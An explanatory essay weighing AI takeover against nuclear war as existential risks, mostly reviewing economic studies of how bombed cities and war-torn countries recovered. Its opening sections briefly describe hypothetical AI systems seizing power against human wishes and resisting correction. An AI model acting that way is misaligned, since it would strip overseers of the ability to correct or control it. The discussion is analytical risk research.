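# How much evidence of recovery should count in ranking AI risk against nuclear catastrophe

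## What is being ranked, and what counts as recovery?

Nuclear war and a world takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) are two of the largest disasters people could cause. Philosophers, forecasters and charitable funders compare them to decide where scarce money and skilled people should go first. Many of them rank AI higher. The philosopher Toby Ord rated AI a 1-in-10 risk to humanity's future and nuclear war a 1-in-1,000 risk. A critic in the comments on *Are we already past the precipice* complained that this gap depends essentially on Ord's view that people would survive a nuclear war. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide by 80,000 Hours for people choosing a career, calls nuclear war one of the most pressing problems in the world but still places it below the organization's highest priorities. The ranking also matters for diplomacy. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky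 wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange.

A common argument for ranking AI higher has three premises:

1. Humanity would probably recover from a nuclear war, even a very large one.
2. Humanity would probably not recover from an AI takeover.
3. A permanent loss is far worse than a temporary loss of similar immediate size.

Anyone who accepts all three premises should worry more about a takeover than about an equally likely nuclear war, even if the war would kill just as many people. But none of the premises concerns how probable either event is. A person could accept the whole argument, believe that nuclear war is much more likely, and sensibly spend a career on nuclear weapons. Figures like Ord's combine the probability of a disaster with the probability that it would be beyond repair once it had happened. The argument from recovery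 concerns only the second probability.

The premises also need different kinds of evidence. There is plenty of historical evidence on how societies recover from destruction, though none on the scale of a large nuclear war. There is no historical case of an AI takeover. The claim about permanent losses is a moral one, and people usually defend it by arguing that such a loss includes the loss of the whole future.

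### How bad, how lasting, and from what cause

A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills or ruins a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity later recovers. Some writers use a much lower threshold. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, editors of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set it at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review by Baum (2009). Both world wars meet that threshold, yet they hardly show on a graph of world population over the last century. The higher threshold is better for comparisons with a large nuclear war, because such a war might kill billions.

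An *existential catastrophe* is an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. "Potential" means, loosely, all the good that people and their descendants could still bring about. The idea comes largely from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes into those that leave no humans, those that leave humans without civilisation, and those that leave civilisation stuck in a terrible form. The last kind involves *lock-in*, which happens when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes able to preserve itself indefinitely.

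So the number of deaths is a poor guide to whether a catastrophe is existential. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps *Homo sapiens* alive, much as people have kept giant pandas alive. That catastrophe would be existential even if nobody died early.

An *AI takeover* is an event in which AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, and humans lose control of their future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the worry that AI systems may come to outsmart people and far exceed humanity's total thinking power. Many of these systems will probably pursue goals, and if those goals conflict with human interests, the systems may prefer a world that they fully control. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes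 takeover from two related dangers: a group of people using AI to seize power for themselves, and a gradual shift to a world too complicated for anyone to control.

"Global" and "existential" describe how bad a disaster is and how long its effects last, while "nuclear war" and "AI takeover" describe what causes it. The definitions don't tie a cause to an outcome, and writers on the subject have described cases of every combination of the two.

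Bostrom thinks it is reasonable to expect that people would eventually rebuild even if a thermonuclear war caused civilisation to collapse everywhere, and he asks anyone who disagrees to explain why they would not. That is a sensible place to put the burden of proof, but a starting assumption does not replace evidence. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, lists the opposite outcome among the standard examples of existential catastrophe, in which an all-out nuclear war leaves a small population living at subsistence level and advanced technological civilisation never re-emerges.

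A nuclear war could also do permanent harm without causing a lasting collapse. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* imagines a war that largely destroys the economies of NATO countries, along with their supply of computer chips, just as powerful AI is arriving. China then dominates the world and the development of that AI, which raises the chance of a permanent dictatorship. In this scenario, factories and cities might be rebuilt within decades, but people would never regain the choice of how to use them. 80,000 Hours gives this possibility little weight because nobody can predict which way a war would push a society's values, and because lock-in over very long periods looks unlikely. The case is hard to classify because the disagreement is partly about AI. Counting that future as an AI disaster would understate the harm done by the war that led to it.

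AI disasters can be recoverable. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed how writers use the phrase "loss of control" and sorted the scenarios by severity and persistence. Their middle category, "bounded" loss of control, covers events that do great damage but can still be contained, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. They reserve "strict" loss of control for events that are maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also allows that humanity might recover from a loss of control, provided that enough working systems remain at every level of society to absorb the failures and rebuild.

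Most of those examples fall short of a takeover, and that difference affects how hard recovery would be. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats an AI system that seeks power as harder to recover from than one that only behaves unpredictably, because the power-seeking system resists correction. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 says that regaining control could be anywhere from expensive to impossible, and that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is.

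The definition of AI takeover given above leaves open whether humans might one day regain control, because defining a takeover as permanent would make the second premise true by definition. It would still be uncertain whether any real event would ever meet that definition. Stix and colleagues found that existing definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that it is, whereas several other documents, including the International AI Safety Report, define it as leaving no clear way to regain control.

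Greaves describes a related difficulty. Suppose a dictatorship used AI to take over the whole world and looked very likely to last forever. People living a year later would naturally call that an existential catastrophe, but they could not know that it was permanent, because the regime might still fall. The same caution applies to collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a society's failure to recover by a particular date does not show that it never will.

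An AI takeover could be permanent without being an existential catastrophe. Greaves argues that if another kind of being replaced humans as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors had the intelligence and capacity for experience that make human lives matter. Many people would reject that view, but it means that an argument for existential catastrophe has to show both that a takeover would be irreversible and that it would destroy most of what was valuable about the future.

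### Four things that might come back

"Recovery" hides a similar ambiguity. When people say that a society recovered from a disaster, they may mean that any of the following came back:

- its population, meaning simply the number of people;
- its output, meaning the value of what the economy produces in a year;
- its industrial capability, meaning the knowledge, plant and supplies it needs to make such things as steel, fertiliser, machine tools and computer chips;
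- its ability to shape the long-term future, meaning that people can still choose where their civilisation is going and change course when they have chosen badly.

Population, economic output and the ability to make advanced machinery often recover together, so they are easy to confuse, but one can return without the others. A ruined country may fill up again with subsistence farmers and remain far poorer than it was. Another may regain its old output by selling oil or grain and importing all its machinery, even though it could not build a turbine on its own. That dependence hardly matters when a disaster hits only one country, because its foreign suppliers are still there, but it would matter a great deal if the disaster struck them as well.

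An exchange on an online forum shows why it matters which kind of recovery is meant. The post *If you leave 1,000 − 10,000 humans alive* proposes that a few thousand survivors would probably be enough for the long-term future to turn out fine. A commenter who works on nuclear risk replied with separate doubts about population, industry and values, each of which could be right even if the others were wrong. The population might take so long to regrow that an asteroid or a supervolcano killed the survivors first. Farming and cities arose independently in several places, which is encouraging, but the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so a second one is less certain. Even a society that regained industry might hold worse values than the present one.

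The distinction between industrial capability and the ability to shape the future is the least familiar of these, and the most important for AI. Bales uses "incapacitation" to mean the loss of people's power to build decent lives for themselves, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something worthwhile. "Disenfranchisement" is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish biological survival, the capacity to run a civilisation, and human agency. They describe a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any say over where their civilisation goes.

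A society could also regain the ability to shape its future with far fewer people than it once had. The Industrial Revolution began in a world of roughly a billion people, about an eighth of today's number. Sienicki and Sienicki note that recovery also doesn't require the return of today's institutions or technologies. A world of two billion people with working universities, mines and power stations, and the ability to remove any tyrant, would have recovered in the sense that matters for the long term, even though its population would be far below today's.

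### Level, trend and share

After deciding what has to recover, we still need a standard for judging whether it has. Three standards are in common use, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. A country has 10 million people, 1 million of them in its largest city. In peacetime the city would gain 200,000 people every decade. A war kills half the people in the city and 1.5 million people elsewhere.

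| | City | Whole country | City's share | City if there had been no war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 1.0 million | 10 million | 10% | 1.0 million |
| Just after | 0.5 million | 8 million | 6% | 1.0 million |
| 10 years later | 0.8 million | 8 million | 10% | 1.2 million |
| 20 years later | 1.0 million | 10 million | 10% | 1.4 million |
| 40 years later | 1.8 million | 18 million | 10% | 1.8 million |

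After ten years the city has made a *relative recovery*, meaning that it has regained its share of the national population. It did so because some 300,000 people moved there from elsewhere in the country. The national population has not grown and is still 2 million short. After twenty years the city achieves *recovery to level*, when it is as large as it was before the disaster. Only after forty does it achieve *recovery to trend*, the size it would have reached without the war. A historian could truthfully report that the city recovered in ten, twenty or forty years, depending on the definition used.

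Recovery to trend is the strictest test but also the least reliable, because how the country would have developed without the war can only be estimated. Recovery to level is easy to check, but in a growing world it is also easy to pass. If growth resumes, the country will eventually return to its old level, however much people lost in the meantime. Relative recovery is useful for studying why cities are where they are, but it has no meaning for humanity as a whole, which is not a share of anything larger and has no unharmed population outside it from which to draw new people.

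The argument for ranking AI above nuclear war depends on recovery in the fourth sense, a regained ability to shape the long-term future. An existential catastrophe permanently removes that ability, so survivors of a nuclear war would have to regain it for the catastrophe to count as temporary. Most of the historical data measure recovery in the first two senses, population and output, because censuses and national accounts record those. A civilisation that has repopulated its cities must meet at least two more conditions to control its future: survivors must be able to restore industry without outside help, and people in the restored world must be free to direct it.

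The same measures, population and output, can mislead in the opposite way for an AI takeover. If the AI systems kept people fed and the economy growing, neither might ever fall, and the two measures alone would show no disaster to recover from.

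## How quickly did bombed cities recover?

Much of what economists know about recovery from destruction comes from studies of bombed cities. Censuses record each city's population before and after a war, and surveys and military records show how much of it the bombs destroyed. Much of this work follows the method of *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002), which examined how 303 Japanese cities fared after the Second World War.

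Allied bombers targeted 66 Japanese cities, destroying almost half of their buildings, about 2.2 million, and two-thirds of productive capacity. About 300,000 people died, and 40% of the population lost their homes. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 burned 16 square miles and killed at least 80,000 people. Yet over the whole war Tokyo lost about half of its built-up area, which was typical of the targeted cities.

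Around 80% of the cities in the study suffered almost no damage, often for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Sapporo was mostly out of range. American planners spared Kyoto because they thought destroying it might stiffen Japanese resistance. An atomic bomb fell on Nagasaki because cloud hid the primary target, Kokura. This uneven bombing let Davis and Weinstein test whether the damaged cities later outgrew the undamaged ones, and by how much.

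### The Japanese regression, step by step

Davis and Weinstein measured each city by its share of Japan's population, so theirs is a study of relative recovery. They worked with the logarithm of that share, *s*, and treated it as the sum of a fixed underlying size, Ω, and a disturbance, ε:

*s*(t) = Ω + ε(t)

A fraction ρ of any disturbance survives into the next period, and a new disturbance, ν, comes on top of it:

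ε(t+1) = ρ·ε(t) + ν(t+1)

If ν is the effect of the bombing, the two equations together imply that:

growth after the war = (ρ − 1) × (change during the war) + other influences

The coefficient to estimate is ρ − 1. Suppose bombing lowers a city's log share by 0.30, a loss of about 26%. If the coefficient is −1, the city's log share then rises by 0.30 and the loss disappears. If it is −0.5, the city regains half of the loss. If it is 0, the city never regains any of the loss, and each shock sets a new starting point.

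A city's growth during the war depended on its earlier growth as well as on bombing. So Davis and Weinstein used only the part of wartime growth that they could predict from the number of dead and missing per resident and the number of buildings destroyed per resident. These two predictors, which economists call instruments, explained about 41% of the variation in city growth between 1940 and 1947.

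The coefficient for 1947 to 1960 was −1.048. A value of −1 means full recovery, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The typical bombed city had thus regained its whole share of the population within 15 years of the end of the war.

That estimate could overstate the recovery. If American bombers hit fast-growing cities hardest, those cities would probably have grown quickly after the war anyway. When Davis and Weinstein controlled for growth between 1925 and 1940, the coefficient for 1960 shrank to −0.759, meaning the cities had made up about three-quarters of the loss. This stricter test comes close to measuring recovery to trend, although the trend is still in cities' shares of population. For 1965, the coefficient was −1.027, and Davis and Weinstein concluded that the effect of the bombing vanishes in less than 20 years. The standard error is 0.163, so the data would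 also fit a recovery of only about 70%. Most of the relative loss had certainly gone by 1965, and probably all of it.

Rebuilding money that the government directed to particular cities seems to have mattered little. A city that received one standard deviation more of it per head was only 2.2% larger in 1960 as a result. The money accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960 in Tokyo, Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Osaka, which had suffered the heaviest destruction and grew by 55% to 96% over that period. The four places that received the most per head were small northern cities that American bombers never targeted. These figures exclude most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies, which went out without regard to location, so comparing cities cannot show how much that aid helped Japan as a whole.

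### Lost buildings and lost people

Most of the population decline in Japan's bombed cities was not due to deaths, which averaged only 1% of the population in the 144 cities that recorded any casualties. The decline came mainly from people who left because their homes had burned down, and many of them may have returned. Among the instruments, the destruction of buildings strongly predicts how much a city shrank, but the estimate for deaths is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A coefficient of −1 therefore describes recovery from the loss of housing much better than recovery from mass death.

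Davis and Weinstein raised this objection themselves and answered it with evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In their data, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, though they note that both figures are too low. Hiroshima's toll was probably about twice as high, since the city government estimates that 140,000 people out of a population of around 350,000 had died by the end of 1945 (cited in Takeda and Yamagishi 2024, *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*).

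Both cities nevertheless returned to their pre-war growth trends. Hiroshima had 136,518 inhabitants in November 1945 and 357,287 in 1955. It regained its pre-war population in about ten years and its pre-war growth trend in about twenty. Returning evacuees alone could not account for this growth, so the rest must have come from newcomers and births. Hiroshima had no obvious appeal to outsiders, since many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against survivors of the bomb, and other cities of similar size were close by.

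The turnover was greatest in the centre, where the bomb killed nearly everyone within a kilometre of the explosion. On Hondori, a shopping street, only about 28% of the shops open in 1958 had stood in the same place before the war. Takeda and Yamagishi also used a simulation to test whether surviving landowners could have revived the centre by coming home. They generously assumed that a fifth of the pre-war population had owned land and that every surviving owner returned to the same block, but the simulated centre still did not recover.

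So a city can recover without most of the people who used to run it, but it is harder to tell whether it can recover without their skills. A second paper on the bombing, Davis and Weinstein's *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, offers some evidence that skills came back too. It followed eight manufacturing industries across 114 Japanese cities and found that a typical city regained its share of the country's manufacturing as well as its population, and tended to return to its old industries. But the workers and managers who moved to Hiroshima had learned their trades elsewhere in Japan. Because the city could replace its dead from outside, its recovery is little evidence of what would happen after a disaster that made skilled people scarce everywhere.

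### Why people went back to the centre of Hiroshima

Takeda and Yamagishi used population records for 174 blocks of Hiroshima to study why people would rebuild a destroyed city centre when the suburbs are still standing. Before the war, the city was densest at its centre and thinned out towards the edges. The bomb reversed this pattern. It destroyed almost every structure within two kilometres, and survivors crowded into the outskirts. By November 1945, the area more than three kilometres from the explosion held 142% of its earlier population. By 1950, the prewar pattern had returned.

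Takeda and Yamagishi ran much the same regression as Davis and Weinstein, but with blocks instead of cities. The coefficient for 1950 was −0.71, a strong recovery for five years but not a complete one. It ranged from −0.74 to −0.90 in versions that controlled for factors such as a block's altitude, its distance from water and railway stations, or its growth before the war. These results should be treated with some caution because the block figures for 1945 to 1950 are partly estimates that Takeda and Yamagishi derived from coarser counts and from the destruction itself.

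Geography does not explain why Hiroshima's centre recovered, because most of the city lies on a flat river delta within six kilometres of the centre and natural advantages differ little from block to block. Takeda and Yamagishi therefore built a model in which residents look ahead when they choose where to live and work, and density itself attracts them. They estimate that a block with 10% more jobs per square kilometre is about 1.9% more productive, and one with 10% more residents is about 1.8% more pleasant to live in. The model reproduces the recovery of 1950 well, but when they removed the benefits of density, the centre no longer recovered.

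Because people in this model are drawn to crowded places, it has more than one possible outcome. In the outcome that matches history, people expect the centre to revive, so they move there, and it revives. In another, nobody expects it to revive, so it stays emptier than it was just after the bombing, and a new centre grows near the port. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium because everyone's expectations come true. The land and the damage are the same in both, so people's expectations may have determined which one happened.

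At first many people doubted that Hiroshima could recover, and a rumour spread that nothing would grow there for 75 years. Takeda and Yamagishi suggest several reasons why people became more optimistic. The city published a recovery plan, though its 1947 reconstruction budget covered only 2.5% of the estimated cost. Tram lines and the site of the ruined castle marked where the centre had been, property rights survived, and people may have shared a story about rebuilding. Takeda and Yamagishi don't claim to know which of these mattered. They infer the role of expectations from their model and have no direct measure of what residents believed in 1945.

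The model also uses Hiroshima's recorded total population, so in the equilibrium where the centre stays ruined, just as many people live in the city, but in other districts. Expectations in the model therefore affect where a city rebuilds, and it leaves open whether pessimism could stop a whole society from rebuilding.

Davis and Weinstein put more weight on geography, partly because of a much longer record. They compared the density of Japan's regions over about 8,000 years, using counts of archaeological sites for the earliest periods and population figures after that. The regions that were densely populated in 1600 were largely still so in 1998, with a correlation of 0.76, even though the country had almost ten times as many people by then. Both accounts could be right, since rivers and harbours may determine which part of a country has cities while expectations determine which streets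 become the centre. Recovery from a worse disaster would be less certain if it depended on expectations, because harbours would survive almost any war but people might lose confidence that others were coming back.

### The other Germany

Germany is the closest comparison with Japan, and its cities recovered less completely. By the end of the war, 45 of its 60 largest cities were in ruins, and the larger cities had lost 40% of their dwellings on average. In *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities During World War II*, Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2002) applied the method used to study Japan to both West and East Germany, using housing loss as the instrument.

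| Places compared | Growth measured up to | Coefficient | Share of the relative loss made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 Japanese cities | 1960 | −1.05 | all |
| 303 Japanese cities, controlling for pre-war growth | 1960 | −0.76 | about three-quarters |
| 303 Japanese cities, controlling for pre-war growth | 1965 | −1.03 | all |
| 174 blocks of Hiroshima | 1950 | −0.71 | about 70% |
| 79 West German cities | 1950 | −0.42 | about 40% |
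| 79 West German cities | 1963 | −0.52 | about half |
| 21 East German cities | 1950 | +0.05 | none |
| 21 East German cities | 1964 | 0.00 | none |

The West German coefficient of −0.52 some 18 years after the war indicates a much weaker recovery than the Japanese one, although later writers often cite it as a repeat of the Japanese result. Brakman and colleagues expected the remaining effect to fade eventually, but this is an extrapolation, since their estimates show only movement toward full recovery.

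Recovery looks better when measured by population size rather than share. Nineteen West German cities lost more than a quarter of their people between 1939 and 1946, and 16 of them regained their 1939 population before 1961. They could regain their old size without regaining their old share because millions of German refugees had arrived from Eastern Europe and from territories that Germany had lost. By 1960 about 3.1 million of these refugees lived in the West German cities in the sample, and they had tended to settle in the less damaged ones. The inflow more than replaced Germany's dead, and in Hiroshima too, people from elsewhere made up for the losses.

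East German cities did not catch up by either test. Of the five that had lost more than 24% of their population, four never returned to the pre-war level. Brakman and colleagues think the economic system is the most likely reason. West Germany set out to restore its large cities and built 3.1 million homes between 1950 and 1961. East Germany, a much smaller country, built 0.5 million, and its planners steered industry and workers towards new towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt instead of the bombed centres. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on about twenty cities under a single government. If it is right, institutions determined whether the same kind of bombing had temporary or permanent effects.

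Members of the same group later found more lasting damage in the west too. Bosker, Brakman and colleagues (2006) tested German cities one at a time instead of estimating an average. In the published version, they found a lasting break in the growth of 17 cities, and the break was downwards in 15 of them. An average can miss such cases because cities that do unusually well offset the ones that never recover.

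A city's surroundings can matter as much as its own buildings. *The Costs of Remoteness* (Redding and Sturm, 2006) examines West German cities close to the border that divided the country after the war. The border cut these cities off from nearby trading partners, and their populations then grew much more slowly than those of other West German cities. Redding and Sturm attribute the slower growth to lost access to markets. Bombed cities in the west had lost their buildings but kept most of their trading partners, while local rebuilding could not restore the trade that the border cities had lost.

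### Vietnam, Laos and the neighbourhoods of Tokyo

Japan and Germany were industrial countries before the war, and perhaps only such countries recover so well. Some economists have argued that damage to a very poor region can be permanent, because people are left with too little to save and invest and fall into a poverty trap. Vietnam is a good place to look for such a trap because it was among the poorest countries in the world and was heavily bombed. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped at least three times the weight of bombs that the American air force had dropped in the Second World War. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing.

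*The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* (Miguel and Roland, 2010) compared 584 districts, of which the most heavily bombed tenth received about 70% of the ordnance. A simple comparison could mislead because commanders did not choose their targets at random, so the study used each district's distance from the 17th parallel as an instrument for how heavily it was bombed. Foreign diplomats had drawn the border between North and South Vietnam along that line in 1954, and much of the worst bombing fell near it.

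"The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam" found no lasting harm to poverty rates, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. Consumption in the bombed districts was still somewhat lower in the early 1990s, but it then grew faster than elsewhere. This evidence is broader than that of the city studies because it covers living standards as well as population. Outside help may again explain part of the recovery, since the Vietnamese state invested more in heavily bombed regions during the early 1980s. Migration may also have contributed, but no reliable data show how many people moved between districts after the war.

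In *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, Miguel and Roland (2023) reported a mistake in their maps. They had placed every district about two degrees of latitude (roughly 220 kilometres) too far north, and had put 17 districts on the wrong side of the border. This could have undermined the results, because the study relied on each district's distance from a line of latitude. But the corrected distances were highly correlated with the original ones after controlling for whether a district had been classed as northern or southern. The estimates changed only modestly, and the main findings were largely unchanged.

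Recovery was worse in neighbouring Laos, where American aircraft dropped more than 2 million tons of ordnance between 1964 and 1973. Yamada and Yamada (2021), in *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, compared villages by population density and by night-time brightness in satellite images, a common proxy for economic activity where statistics are poor. In northern Laos, they found that the bombing was still harming villages' development 40 years after the war. In the south, they found no robust effect, even though the average village there had received more than three times as many bombs per square kilometre, so the amount of bombing cannot explain the difference.

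Unexploded bombs may be part of the answer. About 30% of the bombs dropped on Laos failed to go off, and they contaminated up to a quarter of its villages. Smith's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes a similar finding by the political scientist Erin Lin in Cambodia, where bombs were less likely to explode in soft, fertile soil. The best farmland therefore became the most dangerous, and the communities around it stayed poorer. Davis and Weinstein had chosen the bombing of Japan because the shock was clearly temporary, and the sites of the cities were as good as before once the fires were out. There is less reason to expect a rebound where the ground remains dangerous, because the disaster is still doing harm.

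Tokyo regained its population and then grew rich, but some effects of the bombing lasted. Smith, Masataka Harada and Gaku Ito used aerial photographs to measure how badly the fire raids had damaged each neighbourhood. Decades later, the worst-hit neighbourhoods were less likely to have an officially registered residents' association and did slightly worse on measures such as unemployment and education. These effects are modest, and Smith suggests that they lasted partly because no government programme compensated the victims. They would not appear in the city-level regression, which counts Tokyo as a single place that recovered.

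### What comparisons within a country cannot detect

All the regressions described so far compare places within one country, which limits what they can measure. The change in a city's log share equals the change in its log population minus the change in the nation's log population. The national change is the same for every city, so it has no effect on the coefficient.

The method works because wars damage some cities more than others, but it measures recovery only from that uneven part of the damage. If a war killed half of the people in every city, town and village of a country, each city would keep the same share of the population, and the shares would not show the disaster. If the war halved the cities and spared the countryside, every city's share would fall in the same proportion, which would still leave no differences in damage from which to estimate a recovery. The same coefficient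 of −1 could therefore result whether Japan had regained half of its lost population or all of it.

The migration that helps a bombed city regain its population share might also largely stop in a wider disaster. Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Reversion of the German City System After WWII*, conjectures that a shock which hits all cities evenly causes little migration, since nobody has much reason to prefer one city over another. Population shares would then stay stable because conditions were equally bad everywhere.

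One way around the problem is to compare bombed cities with cities abroad. Nguyen matched each of 52 West German cities with a weighted blend of American cities that had resembled it before the war. The American cities had not been bombed, so the comparison could reveal a loss common to all the German ones. By 1960, 38 of the 52 had caught up with their American counterparts or overtaken them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a draft that Nguyen labelled preliminary and incomplete. Over the long run, it also became easier for the German cities to match their counterparts, because most of the American blends began to shrink around the 1960s and West Germany had meanwhile gained millions of refugees.

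Miguel and Roland acknowledge that their method cannot measure the war's effects on Vietnam as a whole. Bombed and unbombed districts would have ended up alike if the entire country had fallen into a poverty trap, or if people and capital had moved freely between regions. They think Vietnam's fast growth since the early 1990s rules out a national trap. They also point out that its income per head in 2005 was $3,256, against $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, neither of which had fought such a war. The three countries differ in many other ways, and Miguel and Roland call the comparison speculative. But if the war caused any part of that gap, the loss fell on bombed and unbombed districts alike, and comparing the 584 districts could not have detected it.

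## Do whole economies recover from war as cities do?

For whole countries, the classic evidence is as encouraging as the evidence from Japan's cities. In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) studied how major wars changed countries' power, which they measured mainly by total output. They projected each country's pre-war growth forward and compared the projection with what happened. Across 32 cases, winners and neutral countries ended up close to their projected paths. Losers at first fell well behind theirs but returned to them within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the "phoenix factor" and gave it a chapter in their book *The War Ledger* (1980).

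This result is stronger than the Japanese one in one respect. It concerns national totals, so migration within a country cannot explain it, and recovery is measured against the pre-war trend. But the sample consisted mainly of large industrial states that had survived the world wars. The countries defeated in 1945 also caught up during a period of exceptional growth across the rich world, when the pre-war trend was easy to reach.

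A later study by Jacek Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), examined the most severe international and civil wars since 1920, including wars in poorer countries. It found that every country made up its loss of population, but that economic recovery depended on how developed the country had been. The most developed countries recovered from immense destruction within a generation. Less developed countries regained only part of their earlier performance, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty traps. Kugler and his colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each generation's savings supply the next one's capital, so a society that war has left too poor to save may never rebuild. They warn that recovery from the Second World War may be a poor guide to places like Iraq and Afghanistan.

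### What an ordinary war costs

Economists now have data on hundreds of wars, most of them much smaller than the world wars. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of War*, combined records of wars since 1870 with economic data for 60 countries. They mapped 1,737 battles onto present-day borders to separate the countries where armies fought from those that only sent troops abroad. They measured a war's intensity as casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) divided by the pre-war population of the country where it was fought. They then estimated how far the country's output departed from its earlier trend in each of the eight years after the war began.

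In a war with casualties equal to 2% of the population, which is about average, output at the war site reaches its low point, almost 10% below trend, about four years after the outbreak. Output is still about 5% below trend after eight years and takes about 12 years to recover fully, even though half of the wars last two years or less. Countries that fought only on foreign soil show no such fall on average.

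Some of this loss might have happened without a war, because a failing economy can help start one. Federle and colleagues found that growth had often slowed and inflation had often risen before civil wars, but saw no such pattern before wars between states. They therefore repeated the analysis using only wars between states, leaving out six that seemed to have short-term economic motives, such as the Falklands War, and the results hardly changed.

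Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, found larger losses and no recovery. They studied 135 conflicts from the past 75 years that each killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Of these, 78% were civil wars. They compared each country at war with others in its region that stayed free of conflict from five years before the outbreak to ten years after. GDP was 3.3% lower than in the comparison countries at the outbreak and 16% lower ten years later, with an average loss of 12% over the whole period. The ten-year loss was 18% for civil wars and 10% for interstate wars. Countries that were defeated had a 21% loss, while winners had no statistically significant loss.

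These ten years start at the outbreak, so they include the war itself. The median conflict in the sample lasted three years, but the average was about ten because some lasted decades. A minority of countries were therefore still at war at the final measurement. The average loss also falls to 7% without an adjustment for regional trends.

Estimates from a team at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) fall in between. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, studied 170 outbreaks of conflict between 1946 and 2024 and found that output fell by about 3% at first, 7% within five years and 11% within ten. They suggest that their estimates are smaller than Benmelech and Monteiro's partly because countries that stay out of conflict for long periods may differ from war-prone ones in other ways. Even so, when they measured other shocks in the same way, the average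 conflict reduced output more than a banking crisis, a currency crisis, a government default or a severe natural disaster. The estimated loss roughly doubled when they counted only conflicts that killed at least 100 people per million in battle.

### After the fighting stops

To study recovery itself, Chupilkin and Kóczán (2022), in *The economic consequences of war*, tracked economies from the end of each war, using a database of almost 400 wars fought between 1816 and 2014. They compared each country at war with a weighted average of peaceful countries that had similar income, population and growth beforehand, much as Nguyen did for German cities. A year after a war on its own territory, a country's income per head was on average more than 7 percentage points below that of its comparison group. Five years after the war, the gap was about 10 points for civil wars and only 2 for interstate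 wars.

Income per head overstates the recovery because fewer people shared the economy's output. Five years after the end of a war on home soil, the population was about 4% smaller than in the comparison blend, and the stock of buildings, machines and other capital was about 9% smaller. A country with 4% fewer people and 2% less income per head produces about 6% less in total.

Both economists worked at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which used their method to follow countries for longer. According to the EBRD's *The Economics of War and Peace*, income per head caught up with that of comparable peaceful countries within five years in 29% of cases, but was still behind after 25 years in almost half. Both figures compare a country with similar countries, so it could count as behind for 25 years and still be much richer than it was before the war.

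The EBRD's data also suggest that the depth of an economy's collapse does not determine how well it recovers. The median war on home soil cut income per head by 3%, but the 20 worst cut it by 40% to 70%. Those 20 include wars in Liberia, Lebanon and Tajikistan, but also the Second World War in France and Italy, which both went on to become far richer than they had ever been.

Many countries fight another war before they have recovered from the last one. More than half of civil wars are followed by another war within six years, and only about a fifth of all wars are followed by 25 years of peace. Some of the shortfall after 25 years must therefore be due to later wars. Chupilkin and Kóczán avoid this problem in their five-year figures by leaving out wars that came within five years of another, but this also excludes many of the countries with the worst prospects.

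Balima and colleagues compared what happened after 158 conflicts ended. Where peace lasted at least five years, output grew by about 3.8% more over that period than in comparison countries, roughly half of what is typically lost in a conflict's first five years. Where fighting resumed within five years, output did not recover at all. Part of this difference may arise because a reviving economy can help keep the peace. Results also varied widely among the countries where peace held, so an end to the fighting seems necessary for recovery but not sufficient.

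### Why rebuilding is slow

Standard growth theory predicts a quick rebound. When a war destroys half of a country's machines, each new machine should be unusually valuable, so investors should hurry to replace the lost ones. The cities Davis and Weinstein studied fit this prediction well, but most national economies do not. In Benmelech and Monteiro's sample, investment was on average 13% lower after a conflict began and showed no sign of recovering within ten years.

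They think the main reason is credit. Firms usually borrow against their buildings and equipment. War destroys these assets or lowers their value, so banks lend less and firms cannot afford to replace what they lost. That leaves them with little to borrow against the following year. Domestic credit fell by 8% at the outbreak and was down 24% after ten years, a larger fall than in output. Interest rates on loans did not fall, though they probably would have if firms had simply stopped wanting to borrow. Imported machinery also became more expensive, because the typical currency lost almost two-thirds of its value against the dollar.

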